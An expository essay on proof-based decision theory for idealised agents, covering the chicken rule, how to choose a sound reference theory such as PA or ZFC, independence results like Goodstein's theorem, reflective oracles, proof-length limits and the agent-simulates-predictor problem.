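Let uᵢ be the true payoff of action i and fᵢ the first payoff on its list. Action k *dominates* action i if uₖ and fₖ are both higher than fᵢ, with ties settled by a fixed rule. An action is *safe* if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proved that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

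Dominance explains why the agent takes the $5 when the list for the $10 bill begins with $0 and the list for the $5 bill begins with $5. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent records that bill as worth $0 and so doesn't take it. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. The definition of dominance mentions both uₖ and fₖ because the agent might record either for action k.

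The theorem also shows why a designer who doesn't know the true payoffs should put the highest possible one first on every list. Let i be the action whose list begins with the lowest payoff, and suppose that some possible payoff y is higher than that first entry but lower than the maximum. If another action yielded y, it would dominate i, so the agent would not take i even if i yielded the maximum. If every list began with the maximum, the agent would record the maximum as the payoff of any action that PA refuted, and would take that action unless another looked equally good.

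Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only way for such agents to guarantee the best result. This is slightly too strong when there is a highest possible payoff, because a list that begins with the second highest payoff is sometimes harmless, depending on how the agent breaks ties. Benson-Tilsen also compares only search orders, so a quite different kind of agent might not need the rule.

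Benson-Tilsen is not happy with the rule either. An agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious adaptation is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

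Another adaptation is to occasionally take each action at random, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes as the counterpart of the chicken rule. Slepnev had already noticed the drawback that an agent and its copies would have to make the same random choices, which they usually have no reason to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When the agent gives no answer

Step 2 stops the agent if S proves no payoff for some action, even if another action provably yields the highest possible payoff. A commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed counting any action without a provable payoff as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then always choose something, but was reluctant to call it optimal in a world where some actions have no provable payoff.

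Slepnev expects the agent to succeed in roughly the problems people call fair, where only the agent's action affects its payoff, but has no strong argument that the two classes coincide. A problem that rewards agents for having a particular program, whatever the program returns, is unfair. One can design such a problem to make any given decision theory fail, so failing it is only a weak criticism of a theory. Problems that reduce the agent's payoff for time spent thinking are also outside the model, and they are much harder to dismiss.

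Games between different agents are harder to handle. The proof for Newcomb's problem carries over to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs. Slepnev argued that the oracle agent would stop without choosing if its opponent were a different program that cooperates only if S proves that both players will make the same move, but he withdrew the argument when a reader found a mistake. The discussion ended without a solution for different programs, and the participants thought that different payoffs would be harder still.

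A related difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate her and find out what she predicted. It then has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so she ought to predict that it will take both boxes. Nesov proposes applying the chicken rule to her prediction as well. She predicts one-boxing only if she can prove it, and the agent takes both boxes if a search of limited length finds a proof that she predicts one-boxing. If the proofs are in a sound theory, this search can't succeed, because she would then have proved that the agent takes one box when it actually takes both. The agent therefore has to decide without knowing her prediction. Nesov hopes that she can then prove that it takes one box, but leaves this as an open problem. Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, asked how the agent should know which parts of the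 world to keep itself from predicting. Nesov tentatively answered that it might keep itself from predicting all sorts of facts, provided it can still predict them given its own action.

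## Choosing the axioms of the reference theory

The oracle agent can use any sound theory S that proves the utility of each action, so its designer has to choose one. The table compares six candidates, each of which proves everything the ones above it prove.

Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, lies between Q and PA. It has defining equations for every function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, and it allows induction only for formulas without "for all" or "there is". PA+n adds n consistency statements to PA, so PA+2 is PA+1 plus Con(PA+1). ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, proves sentences about numbers because sets can represent numbers. The table is based on the assumption that everything ZFC proves about numbers is true. The table's fourth column concerns Goodstein's theorem about number sequences.

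| Theory | Axioms | A truth it does not prove | Proves Goodstein's theorem | Can leave an untaken action open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Basic rules for successor, addition and multiplication | No number is its own successor | No | Yes |
| PRA | Equations for the primitive recursive functions, limited induction | A simpler version of Goodstein's theorem | No | Yes |
| PA | Q with induction for every formula | PA is consistent | No | Yes |
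| PA+n | PA with n statements of consistency | PA+n is consistent | No | Yes |
| Arithmetic provable in ZFC | Every sentence about numbers that ZFC proves | ZFC is consistent | Yes | Yes |
| True arithmetic | Every true sentence about numbers | None | Yes | No |

### Why consistency is not enough

A consistent theory can still lead the agent to choose badly. Let S be PA+¬Con(PA), which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. S is consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose an oracle agent uses S in Newcomb's problem and checks one-boxing (action 1) before two-boxing (action 2).

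1. S proves that PA is inconsistent. Every proof in PA is also a proof in S, so S proves that S is inconsistent.
2. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so S proves that S refutes A()=1.
3. The chicken rule makes the agent take action 1 if S refutes it. S therefore proves A()=1, and so it refutes A()=2.
4. In fact S is consistent. Since it proves A()=1, it does not refute A()=1, and the agent gets past the first check. At the second check the agent finds that S refutes A()=2, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

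The payoffs don't affect this. If the agent checked two-boxing first, it would take one box and get the million, but only because it checked one-boxing second. Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out the general rule that an agent with two actions takes whichever it checks second if S is consistent but becomes inconsistent when Con(S) is added.

Agents with more actions need a slightly stronger condition, 1-consistency. Cheng (2024), in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*, calls a theory 1-consistent if there is no finite check for which it proves both that some number passes and, for each particular number, that it fails. PA+¬Con(PA) is not 1-consistent, because it proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and also proves, for each particular number, that it does not. According to *1-Consistency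 and the Diamond*, a theory is 1-consistent exactly when it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. A Π1 sentence, such as Con(PA), states that all numbers pass some finite check.

If S is 1-consistent, the agent never uses the chicken rule, however many actions it has. Suppose it did use the rule, and let a be the first action on its list that S refutes. S then proves that S refutes a. Add to S the true Π1 sentences stating that S refutes none of the actions before a. The enlarged theory proves that the agent reaches a and takes it, but it also refutes a. S is therefore inconsistent with those true sentences, so it is not 1-consistent.

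### A payoff that PA does not prove

A sound theory can be too weak to prove what an action pays. Q cannot prove the payoff of a bet that pays if no number is its own successor. For PA, the best-known example comes from the sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944.

To find the term after 266, we write 266 as a sum of powers of 2, and do the same with the exponents until no number larger than 2 remains. This gives 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. We then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. The result, 3^(3^(3+1)) + 3^(3+1) + 2, has 39 digits. For the next term, we replace every 3 with 4 and subtract 1, which gives a number with more than 600 digits. The sequence that starts at 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts at 4 also reaches 0, but it takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps.

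Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible independence results for Peano arithmetic*, explain why every such sequence ends. They replace the base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal number. Changing the 2s to 3s then leaves the ordinal unchanged, while subtracting 1 makes it smaller, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. This argument works in PA for towers of exponents up to any fixed height. But Kirby and Paris proved that PA does not prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, because the lengths of these sequences outgrow every function that PA proves to be defined for all numbers.

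Simpler sequences do the same for PRA. If we change only the main base and not the exponents, the sequences still end, but their lengths outgrow every primitive recursive function. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) uses this to show that the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ1 formulas does not prove that they all end. PRA is no stronger than this fragment, so PRA does not prove this either, although PA does.

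Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 10 if every Goodstein sequence ends and 0 otherwise, while action 2 yields 5. A program cannot check all the sequences, so a formula has to define the utility, as in Nisan's agents. (If U() were a program that returned 10 for action 1, even Q would be strong enough.) Every Goodstein sequence ends, so action 1 yields 10, but PA does not prove this.

Adding consistency statements such as Con(PA) to PA is not enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. According to Cheng, PA proves that the theorem is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, and also to the Paris–Harrington principle, a statement about colouring finite sets. *Some Problems in Logic* (2019) adds that PA does not prove this principle even with every true Π1 sentence as an extra axiom. Con(PA), Con(PA+1) and so on are all true Π1 sentences, so no PA+n proves Goodstein's theorem. Adding the single axiom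 that PA is 1-consistent, however, is enough. ZFC also proves the theorem, and so does ACA, a much weaker theory of numbers and sets of numbers, as Taranovsky (2006) pointed out on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list.

One might expect an oracle agent that uses PA to stop at step 2, because PA does not prove that action 1 pays 10. In fact it takes the 5. Let X be the implication "if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing", and suppose that PA proves X. There are two cases:

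- If PA+1 is consistent, the agent does not use the chicken rule. It compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2, so X is true because its if-part is false.
- If PA+1 is inconsistent, PA proves its own inconsistency and so is not 1-consistent. Some Goodstein sequence then never ends, action 1 pays nothing, and X is true again.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □X → X and therefore, by Löb's theorem, X. The chicken rule blocks a spurious payoff only when the theory also proves the genuine one, because refuting the action requires both proofs. A theory too weak to prove the genuine payoff can therefore give a wrong one where one would expect none. The same argument works for PA+n. If the agent uses ZFC, which proves that action 1 pays 10, it takes action 1 and gets 10.

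The Goodstein bet also shows why 1-consistency cannot replace soundness. Suppose the bet is reversed, so that action 1 pays 10 if some Goodstein sequence never ends and nothing otherwise. Let S be PA with the false axiom that such a sequence exists. S is 1-consistent, because PA together with every true Π1 sentence does not refute this axiom. The agent never uses the chicken rule, but S proves that action 1 pays 10, so the agent takes it and gets nothing. A sound theory rules out this kind of loss, as *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* explains.

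### How much strength to ask for

Stronger theories have similar gaps, so whichever theory a designer picks, someone can define a payoff that it does not settle. One of Cheng's examples is the theorem that for every k there is an N such that, in any list of N finite graphs where the i-th has at most k + i vertices, some later graph can be turned into an earlier one by deleting or contracting edges and deleting isolated points. Harvey Friedman, Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour showed that a fragment of second-order arithmetic much stronger than PA cannot prove this theorem. Friedman has also found combinatorial statements about numbers that ZFC neither proves nor refutes.

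It is unclear how often this would matter. Cheng cites the logician Ulrich Kohlenbach, who argues that ordinary mathematics seldom needs more than PRA and very rarely needs more than PA. Once a theory proves every payoff from the code of U() alone, an agent that moves to a stronger sound theory takes the same action, because the stronger theory contains the same proofs and its soundness excludes any other payoff.

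Adding axioms is also risky, because each one has to be true. If a designer adds one that contradicts the others, the theory refutes every action, and the agent takes whichever it checks first.

Q can already prove that any halting program halts, so Freund (2017), in *Proof lengths for instances of the Paris–Harrington principle*, compares the lengths of proofs in different theories. Suppose an action earns a reward if the Goodstein sequence that starts at 4 reaches 0. Q proves that it does, but the obvious proof goes through more than 10^121,000,000 terms. With induction for Σ1 formulas, the argument about ordinals gives a proof short enough to write down.

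Freund's own result concerns the Paris–Harrington principle. According to this principle, for any numbers k, m and n there is a number N with the following property. However we colour the n-element subsets of {0, ..., N − 1} with k colours, there is a set of at least m of these numbers whose n-element subsets all have the same colour, and which has at least as many members as its smallest member. For each fixed k and n, PA has a fairly short and natural proof that such an N exists for every m. As n increases, these proofs apply induction to more complicated formulas. Freund shows that if we allow induction only for formulas one level simpler, the length of the proofs for certain cases outgrows every function of n that PA proves to be defined for all numbers.

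An agent that searches only proofs up to a fixed length may therefore do better with a stronger theory, even where Q would eventually give the same answer. Induction also helps such an agent recognise its copies, because proving that a differently written program always agrees with A() usually requires a general argument about runs of any length.

### Why the theory must be incomplete

As a reference theory, true arithmetic is sound and settles every payoff, but it also settles what the agent does, even for an oracle agent, whose action PA leaves open. If the agent takes action 1, A()=2 is false, so true arithmetic refutes it and contains every implication with A()=2 as its antecedent. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the example that if the agent takes action 2, Santa appears.

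The chicken rule cannot fix this. An agent that applied the rule to true arithmetic would take an action whenever it was true that it did not take that action. This is impossible, so no formula of arithmetic describes such an agent. The agent would have to check whether sentences about itself are true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the true sentences.

A reference theory therefore has to prove what follows from each action without refuting any of the actions. In terms of models, the agent must take each action in some model of the theory, and the payoff must be the same in every model where the agent takes that action. PA meets both conditions for an oracle agent that uses PA in Newcomb's problem. True arithmetic fails the first, because the same sentences are true in all its models and so the agent takes the same action in all of them.

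Whether a theory leaves an action open also depends on the agent. Like set theory, PA+2 is too strong to evaluate the option that an oracle agent using PA doesn't take, because it proves that PA+1 is consistent. But PA+2 would work for an agent that used PA+2.

### Whether the numbers single out one theory

Many theories are sound, strong enough for a given problem and suitably incomplete. We cannot choose between them by asking which one describes only the ordinary numbers, because every first-order theory of arithmetic, including PA and true arithmetic, has nonstandard models.

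Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing* is a dialogue with a logician who has never heard of numbers. The logician keeps finding unintended structures that fit the description so far, until the two settle on an induction axiom that covers all properties of numbers, not only those a formula can express. This axiom is second-order because it generalises over properties as well as numbers.

With this axiom, any two structures that fit the description have the same form, so logicians call the theory categorical. To show that they have the same form, we match the zero of one with the zero of the other, then match their successors, and so on. The matched objects include zero and the successor of every matched object, so by the axiom they include every object. Yudkowsky concludes that the axioms identify what we are talking about when we talk about numbers, and that every meaningful statement about numbers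 is therefore already true or false.

The second-order axioms are too strong for a reference theory. Their only model, up to isomorphism, is the standard natural numbers, so the arithmetical sentences that follow from them are exactly the true ones. For every action the agent doesn't take, the axioms therefore imply that the agent doesn't take it.

We could instead count only what can be proved with the standard rules of second-order logic. *Second-Order Logic*, a later dialogue in the same series, explains that these rules match those of a first-order theory with two kinds of objects, numbers and collections of numbers. This theory proves more about numbers than PA and less than ZFC. According to *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, it proves Goodstein's theorem. It could serve as a reference theory, but it has nonstandard models like the others, so we have no better reason to consider it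 the right theory.

In *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), the economist Steven Landsburg objects to the argument from categoricity itself. He points out that the proof of categoricity relies on a good deal of set theory, so Yudkowsky has explained numbers only by taking sets for granted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic*, either "every set of objects" has a fixed meaning, in which case we are assuming certain mathematical concepts, or we have to consider the various meanings it might have.

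Set theory does not supply a fixed meaning by itself, because it has many models too. Assuming that ZFC proves no falsehoods about numbers, Con(ZFC) is true in some of its models and false in others. In a discussion of Landsburg's essay, one participant suggested that the same statements about numbers are true in every model, and that the models differ only in which sets of numbers exist. Another replied that if the models differ on Con(ZFC), they must differ about numbers. The reply is correct, since Con(ZFC) is a statement about numbers, and a model in which it is false contains a nonstandard number that encodes a proof of a contradiction. Second-order induction picks out one structure of numbers within each model of set theory, but it does not determine which model we are in.

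Yudkowsky's answer in *Second-Order Logic* appeals to physical time. Suppose a machine searches for a contradiction in PA. We expect never to see it halt, although it does halt at a nonstandard time in some models of PA. The other speaker replies that the same prediction follows from ZFC, so second-order logic is unnecessary. But ZFC has models in which a machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC halts, and we don't expect to see that either. Yudkowsky argues that we rule out all these cases because we take every moment to be a finite number of steps from the start. This is a plausible account of what we believe, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning.

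Landsburg thinks that the numbers are simply there and we know them by intuition. He adds in *The Number Devil* (2012) that almost all mathematicians believe in one standard model of arithmetic, whereas no model of set theory stands out like this. Some philosophers are less sure that arithmetic has a single standard model. Hilary Putnam argued that nothing in our use of mathematical language determines which of its many models we mean. Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets, and that the numbers of any one universe look nonstandard from another. On a view like this, there may be no single intended structure of numbers, and some theories would be neither definitely sound nor definitely unsound.

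This would affect the example of PA+¬Con(PA). The agent took both boxes because the oracle, asked whether S refutes one-boxing, correctly answered no. An oracle whose answers matched a nonstandard model of S, in which some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, would answer yes, and the agent would take one box, as S proves. A thoroughgoing pluralist cannot say what the agent does until someone specifies which structure the oracle describes.

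A good reply to this kind of pluralism starts from Landsburg's observation that anyone who understands what a proof is already understands finite sequences of steps, and so knows a lot about numbers. If "finite" were ambiguous, it would also be ambiguous which strings of symbols are axioms of PA and which are proofs, and nobody could specify a reference theory. The ordinary numbers are the ones we reach from 0 in finitely many steps, so they are definite if "finite" is.

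Many decisions do not depend on whether pluralists are right. If a program halts and pays out, it does so in every model of Q, so pluralists and their opponents agree about the payoff. They may disagree about whether the bet that all Goodstein sequences terminate has a definite payoff, but no finite amount of checking could settle that bet anyway.

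## Using a theory that no algorithm can decide

Whichever sound theory a designer picks, the agent has to find out what the theory proves. A program can list every theorem of Q, PA or ZFC by generating all the proofs, so it eventually finds a proof of any sentence that has one. If a sentence has no proof, the search never ends. But the oracle agent also has to determine when no proof exists, because it continues past the chicken rule only if there is no action that its theory proves it won't take.

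Deciding what PA proves is exactly as hard as the halting problem. If you could solve the halting problem, you could find out whether PA proves S by checking whether a program that searches PA's theorems for S ever halts. Conversely, if you had a provability oracle for PA, you could find out whether a program halts by asking the oracle whether PA proves that it halts. If the program halts, PA proves that it does, because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If the program runs forever, PA does not prove that it halts, because PA is sound. PA may be unable to prove that the program runs forever, but a "no" from the oracle is enough to show that it does.

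Two problems have the same Turing degree if a program with the answers to either could solve the other. The argument about PA also applies to Q and ZFC, so the sets of theorems of all three theories have the degree of the halting problem. Choosing weaker axioms therefore doesn't let a designer use a less powerful oracle.

### Completing PA by guessing

No consistent extension of PA is decidable, but some extensions are easier to decide than PA. The consistent guessing problem, named by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, helps show how. You are given a program that returns "true", returns "false" or runs forever. If it returns something, you must give the same answer. If it runs forever, either answer is acceptable.

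No program G can solve this problem, because G would give the wrong answer about a program that runs G on its own code and returns the opposite.

A complete and consistent extension of PA does solve it. Given a program, we answer "true" if the extension contains the sentence "this program returns true", and "false" otherwise. PA proves the sentence if the program returns "true" and refutes it if the program returns "false", so our answer is correct in both cases. *Peano Arithmetic and Π₁⁰-Classes* (Soare 2016) describes such extensions as paths through a tree. At each fork, one branch adds the next sentence of arithmetic to PA and the other adds its negation. A program can prune a branch when it finds a contradiction in it. Every infinite path that is never pruned is a complete and consistent theory. No program can always tell which branches will be pruned, because the shortest proof of a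 contradiction may be very long.

An oracle for consistent guessing is enough to find a surviving path. At each fork, we give the oracle a program that searches both branches for a contradiction. The program returns "true" if it first finds one on the branch with the negation, and "false" if it first finds one on the branch with the sentence itself. We add the sentence if the oracle answers "true" and the negation if it answers "false". If one branch contains a contradiction, the oracle's answer leads to the other. If neither does, either branch is safe.

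*The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves its title by contradiction. Suppose some program could turn any guessing oracle into a halting oracle. We could then rewrite every machine that uses a halting oracle as one that uses a guessing oracle. The original would halt exactly when the new machine halts with every possible guessing oracle. Whenever a machine halts with all of them, a finite proof shows it using only facts about what various programs return. An ordinary program could therefore list all such machines, and a halting oracle could decide whether a given machine ever appears on the list. A halting oracle could then decide whether any machine that uses a halting oracle halts, which is impossible because such a machine could check whether it halts and then do the opposite.

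A commenter there notes that this also follows from the low basis theorem, which states that every infinite binary tree that a program can generate has a *low* path. A path is low if the halting problem for machines that can consult it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. Soare's tree therefore has a low path, which is a complete and consistent extension of PA, and a machine that can consult this extension still can't solve the ordinary halting problem.

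A low extension, however, contains false sentences. It contains PA, so it contains "this program halts" for every program that does halt. If it contained no such sentence about a program that runs forever, we could solve the halting problem by looking up the answers in it, which is impossible with a low theory. It must therefore contain "this program halts" for some program that runs forever. This can happen because a path through the tree only has to avoid contradictions, and false sentences can be consistent with PA.

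A single completion of PA, like true arithmetic, refutes every action but one, so it can't serve as the reference theory. If PA refutes neither action, a designer could complete PA+"A()=1" and PA+"A()=2" separately. In Newcomb's problem, both completions would give the right payoffs, because PA proves the payoff that follows from each action. Where PA doesn't prove a payoff, the completions would still give one, but only as a guess.

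### Truth and the worlds where the agent acts otherwise

True arithmetic is much harder to decide than PA. Logicians measure how hard a sentence is to decide by how often it alternates between "there is" and "for all". A Σ1 sentence states that some number passes a finite check, and a halting oracle can tell whether it is true. A Σ2 sentence states that there is a number x such that, for every y, the pair passes a finite check. A machine with a halting oracle can test such a sentence by trying each x in turn and stopping if the oracle shows that a search for a y that fails the check would never end. The sentence is true exactly when this machine halts, but a halting oracle cannot decide whether machines that use a halting oracle will halt. Each further alternation requires a stronger oracle. These levels form the arithmetical hierarchy, and true arithmetic lies above all of them because it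 includes the true sentences from every level.

Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines truth has a short proof. Suppose a formula True(x) held of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. The diagonal lemma would supply a sentence L equivalent to "True does not hold of the code number of L". L would then be true exactly when True did not hold of its code number, which contradicts the assumption about True. Each level of the hierarchy has a formula that defines truth for the sentences of that level, but no single formula works for all levels.

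The worlds in which an oracle agent acts differently are also uncomputable. If the agent takes one box, the sentence "the agent takes both boxes" is false of the ordinary natural numbers. If PA doesn't refute that sentence, it is true in some models of PA, all of them nonstandard. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can compute addition in a countable nonstandard model of PA, however we label its elements.

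The proof shows that if we could compute addition in a nonstandard model of PA, we could solve the consistent guessing problem, which no program can do. PA proves that for every s there is a number c such that, for each n up to s, the nth prime divides c exactly when the nth program returns "true" within s steps. In the model, let s be greater than every ordinary number. If the nth program really returns "true", it does so after an ordinary number of steps, so the nth prime divides c. If the program really returns "false", the prime does not divide c. We could therefore solve the guessing problem by checking whether the nth prime divides c. To check this for a prime p using addition, we would try one element q after another until p copies of q plus some remainder smaller than p added up to c.

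When an oracle agent turns down an option, we therefore can't evaluate that option by simulating a world in which the agent takes it. We can only work out what the reference theory implies about all such worlds, which is enough when the theory proves the payoff.

### Oracles for machines that use the same oracle

An agent with a provability oracle has a further problem if its predictor also has such an oracle. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that two deterministic players can't both predict each other in this game, since whoever was going to lose would switch. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it only answers questions about ordinary programs, and the opponent is a machine with an oracle.

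A stronger oracle would cover such opponents only as long as they couldn't use it too. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same regress for ideal prediction. The best predictor of data sources that use a given oracle can't be computed with that oracle. A stronger oracle makes it computable, but if the sources can use the stronger oracle too, their best predictor can't be computed with that oracle either.

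Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the regress by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a machine M, which may itself use the oracle, and a probability p. The oracle must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A machine can query the oracle about whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were above one half, the machine would return 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and r would be 0. A similar contradiction rules out any r below one half, so the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability.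 Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all machines at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(a) be the utility of action a on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that returns 1 with probability ½ + (u(1) − u(0))/2, asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half, and takes the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) as its action. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 0.20 and 0.15. The probability is then 0.475, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. Two such agents playing Matching Pennies each show heads half the time, because the oracle has no other consistent way to answer. In general, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

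But the oracle does not supply a logical counterfactual, because its designer must already have a program for what happens if the agent does a. Fallenstein and colleagues use the program that CDT requires, in which a replaces the agent's action and the other programs run as before. If the two robots that happen to have the same program used this oracle, both would therefore defect. They would cooperate if the designer changed the action of every copy, but then someone would have to specify which programs are copies.

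A reflective oracle is not computable, since a machine that could compute the answer to a question about itself could reliably do the opposite. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show that one can still be *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that they converge on the right ones, although nobody can tell when they are close enough. At stage k the program considers tables that answer the first k queries with multiples of 2^−k. It runs each machine for k steps to check in finite time whether a table is consistent so far, and it looks for an infinite sequence of tables, each refining the one before.

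The advantage of a reflective oracle over a provability oracle is that a single one can also answer questions about the agents that use it. Limit-computability alone is no advantage, because what PA proves is limit-computable too, by a program that answers "no" until it finds a proof. A reflective oracle may also be weaker than a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can solve the halting problem by consulting an arbitrary reflective oracle, and the commenter who explained the low basis theorem adds that some reflective oracles are low. The oracle's answers about machines that never halt are largely arbitrary, as in consistent guessing.

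Later work has extended the construction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) allows machines with more than two possible outputs and describes limit-computable strategies for players who don't know which game they are in. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is close to a best response to the others tends to 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that are part of the universe they predict, and a single oracle can serve agents with different prior beliefs. Kusum shows that a predictor built from a reflective oracle can learn a rule that covers only part of its data. For example, it can learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before, even if no program could generate the odd-numbered bits.

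### Limiting the length of proofs

An agent that searches only proofs of limited length needs no oracle. The limit has to be on symbols rather than lines, because a line can be of any length, and for some proof systems no algorithm can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines.

Trying every string as a possible proof is infeasible even with a short length limit, because an alphabet of 16 symbols gives 16^100, or about 10^120, strings of 100 symbols. A better program would build its proofs from the code of U(). Logical induction avoids waiting for proofs by giving unsettled sentences probabilities and revising them over time.

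*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls the limit a "magic constant". Slepnev's later agent sets its own limit of 10^L, where L is the length of the longest proof it started from. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* asked why L + 1 would not be enough. The reply was that a proof of a different payoff for the same action might then be only ten symbols longer, and the shorter proof would hardly deserve more trust. The discussion ended with the concession that L + 1 should work in practice and that the larger number mainly makes it easier to prove things about the agent, so the choice of constant still depends on what the designer wants to prove.

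A capped agent also lacks the protection that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an oracle agent, because the theorem does not rule out proofs of more limited consistency statements. Another reader of the same post cites results showing that, for each n, set theory proves that it has no proof of a contradiction of at most n symbols, and that the length of these consistency proofs grows only polynomially with n. A capped agent therefore relies on the refutations of its untaken actions being too long to find.

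The search takes time, and the predictor may have a deadline. Suppose she runs the agent for N steps and leaves the box empty if it hasn't finished. Let N be a 40-digit number with no shorter description. Any proof about U() must include the code of U(), which contains N. An agent that tries all strings in order of length must try more than 10^40 of them before it reaches one long enough to contain such a proof, which takes more than N steps. An oracle agent would not have this problem, because its oracle answers at once.

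### Agent simulates predictor

Raising the limit can make the agent poorer, as in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can simulate a weaker predictor. Gary Drescher described this problem, now called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor relies on general facts about the agent's decision theory and computing power, and the payoffs are the usual ones:

| | She predicts one box | She predicts two boxes |
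|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor can search proofs of up to a million symbols, and the agent can search proofs long enough to record the predictor's entire search. The agent runs the predictor's program, learns her prediction and takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whatever she predicted. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find without running the agent, so she leaves the million-dollar box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run her program, but could prove that she would predict its choice correctly, would take one box and get $1,000,000.

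*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two formal models. In both, the agent searches for a proof that some action yields the best payoff, then the next best, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

In one model, the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols and the predictor searches all PA proofs. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it has a short proof that the predictor predicts one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. ZFC therefore also has a short proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The agent finds no proof that either choice yields $1,001,000, because it would act on such a proof and not get the money, which would make ZFC unsound. It therefore takes one box. PA can verify the agent's finite run, so the predictor fills the box.

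In the other model, the predictor can use ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the agent can use PA proofs of any length. The predictor's run is finite, so PA can verify it and prove what she predicts. If she predicts one box, the agent finds a proof that taking both yields $1,001,000. If she predicts two, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000, from taking both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the $1,000,000 box empty.

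A commenter remarks that the agent may be right to take both boxes here, since PA doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent and so gives the agent no reason to trust her. But the same commenter finds it worrying that PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0" and doesn't prove "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000", which is the conditional FDT's advocates want. In these models, the result seems to depend on what the agent can prove about the prediction. The agent does well if it can prove that the prediction matches its choice without also proving what the prediction is.

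Replacing the length limits with oracles does not solve the problem. In *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, the agent has an oracle for what follows from PA plus all true Π1 sentences, and the predictor has an oracle for ZFC. The predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes whatever she predicts, and the agent again gets $1,000.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simpler example with two players. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the other player is an excellent predictor writes 9. The other player predicts this and writes 1, since any larger number would pay nothing. The better predictor gets $1 and the human gets $9.

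One possible remedy is for the agent to ignore what it could work out. In the example with the million-symbol limit, it may be able to prove that using any longer proof will earn it only $1,000, and so decide to act on a shorter one. But this requires the agent to choose how to decide as well as what to do, and the proof-searching agents can't choose how to decide. The payoff depends on how the agent decides as well as on what it decides, but dismissing the problem as unfair for that reason seems too quick, since most real predictors judge people from general knowledge and don't simulate them.

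### Theories that an algorithm can decide

The decidable alternatives to PA are too weak or too strange for this purpose, apart from provability logic, which keeps only a simple part of what can be said about proofs. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, is too weak. Its decision procedure removes "there is" and "for all" one at a time, for example by replacing "there is an x such that x + x = y" with "y is even". This leaves only comparisons and remainders of particular numbers, which a program can check.

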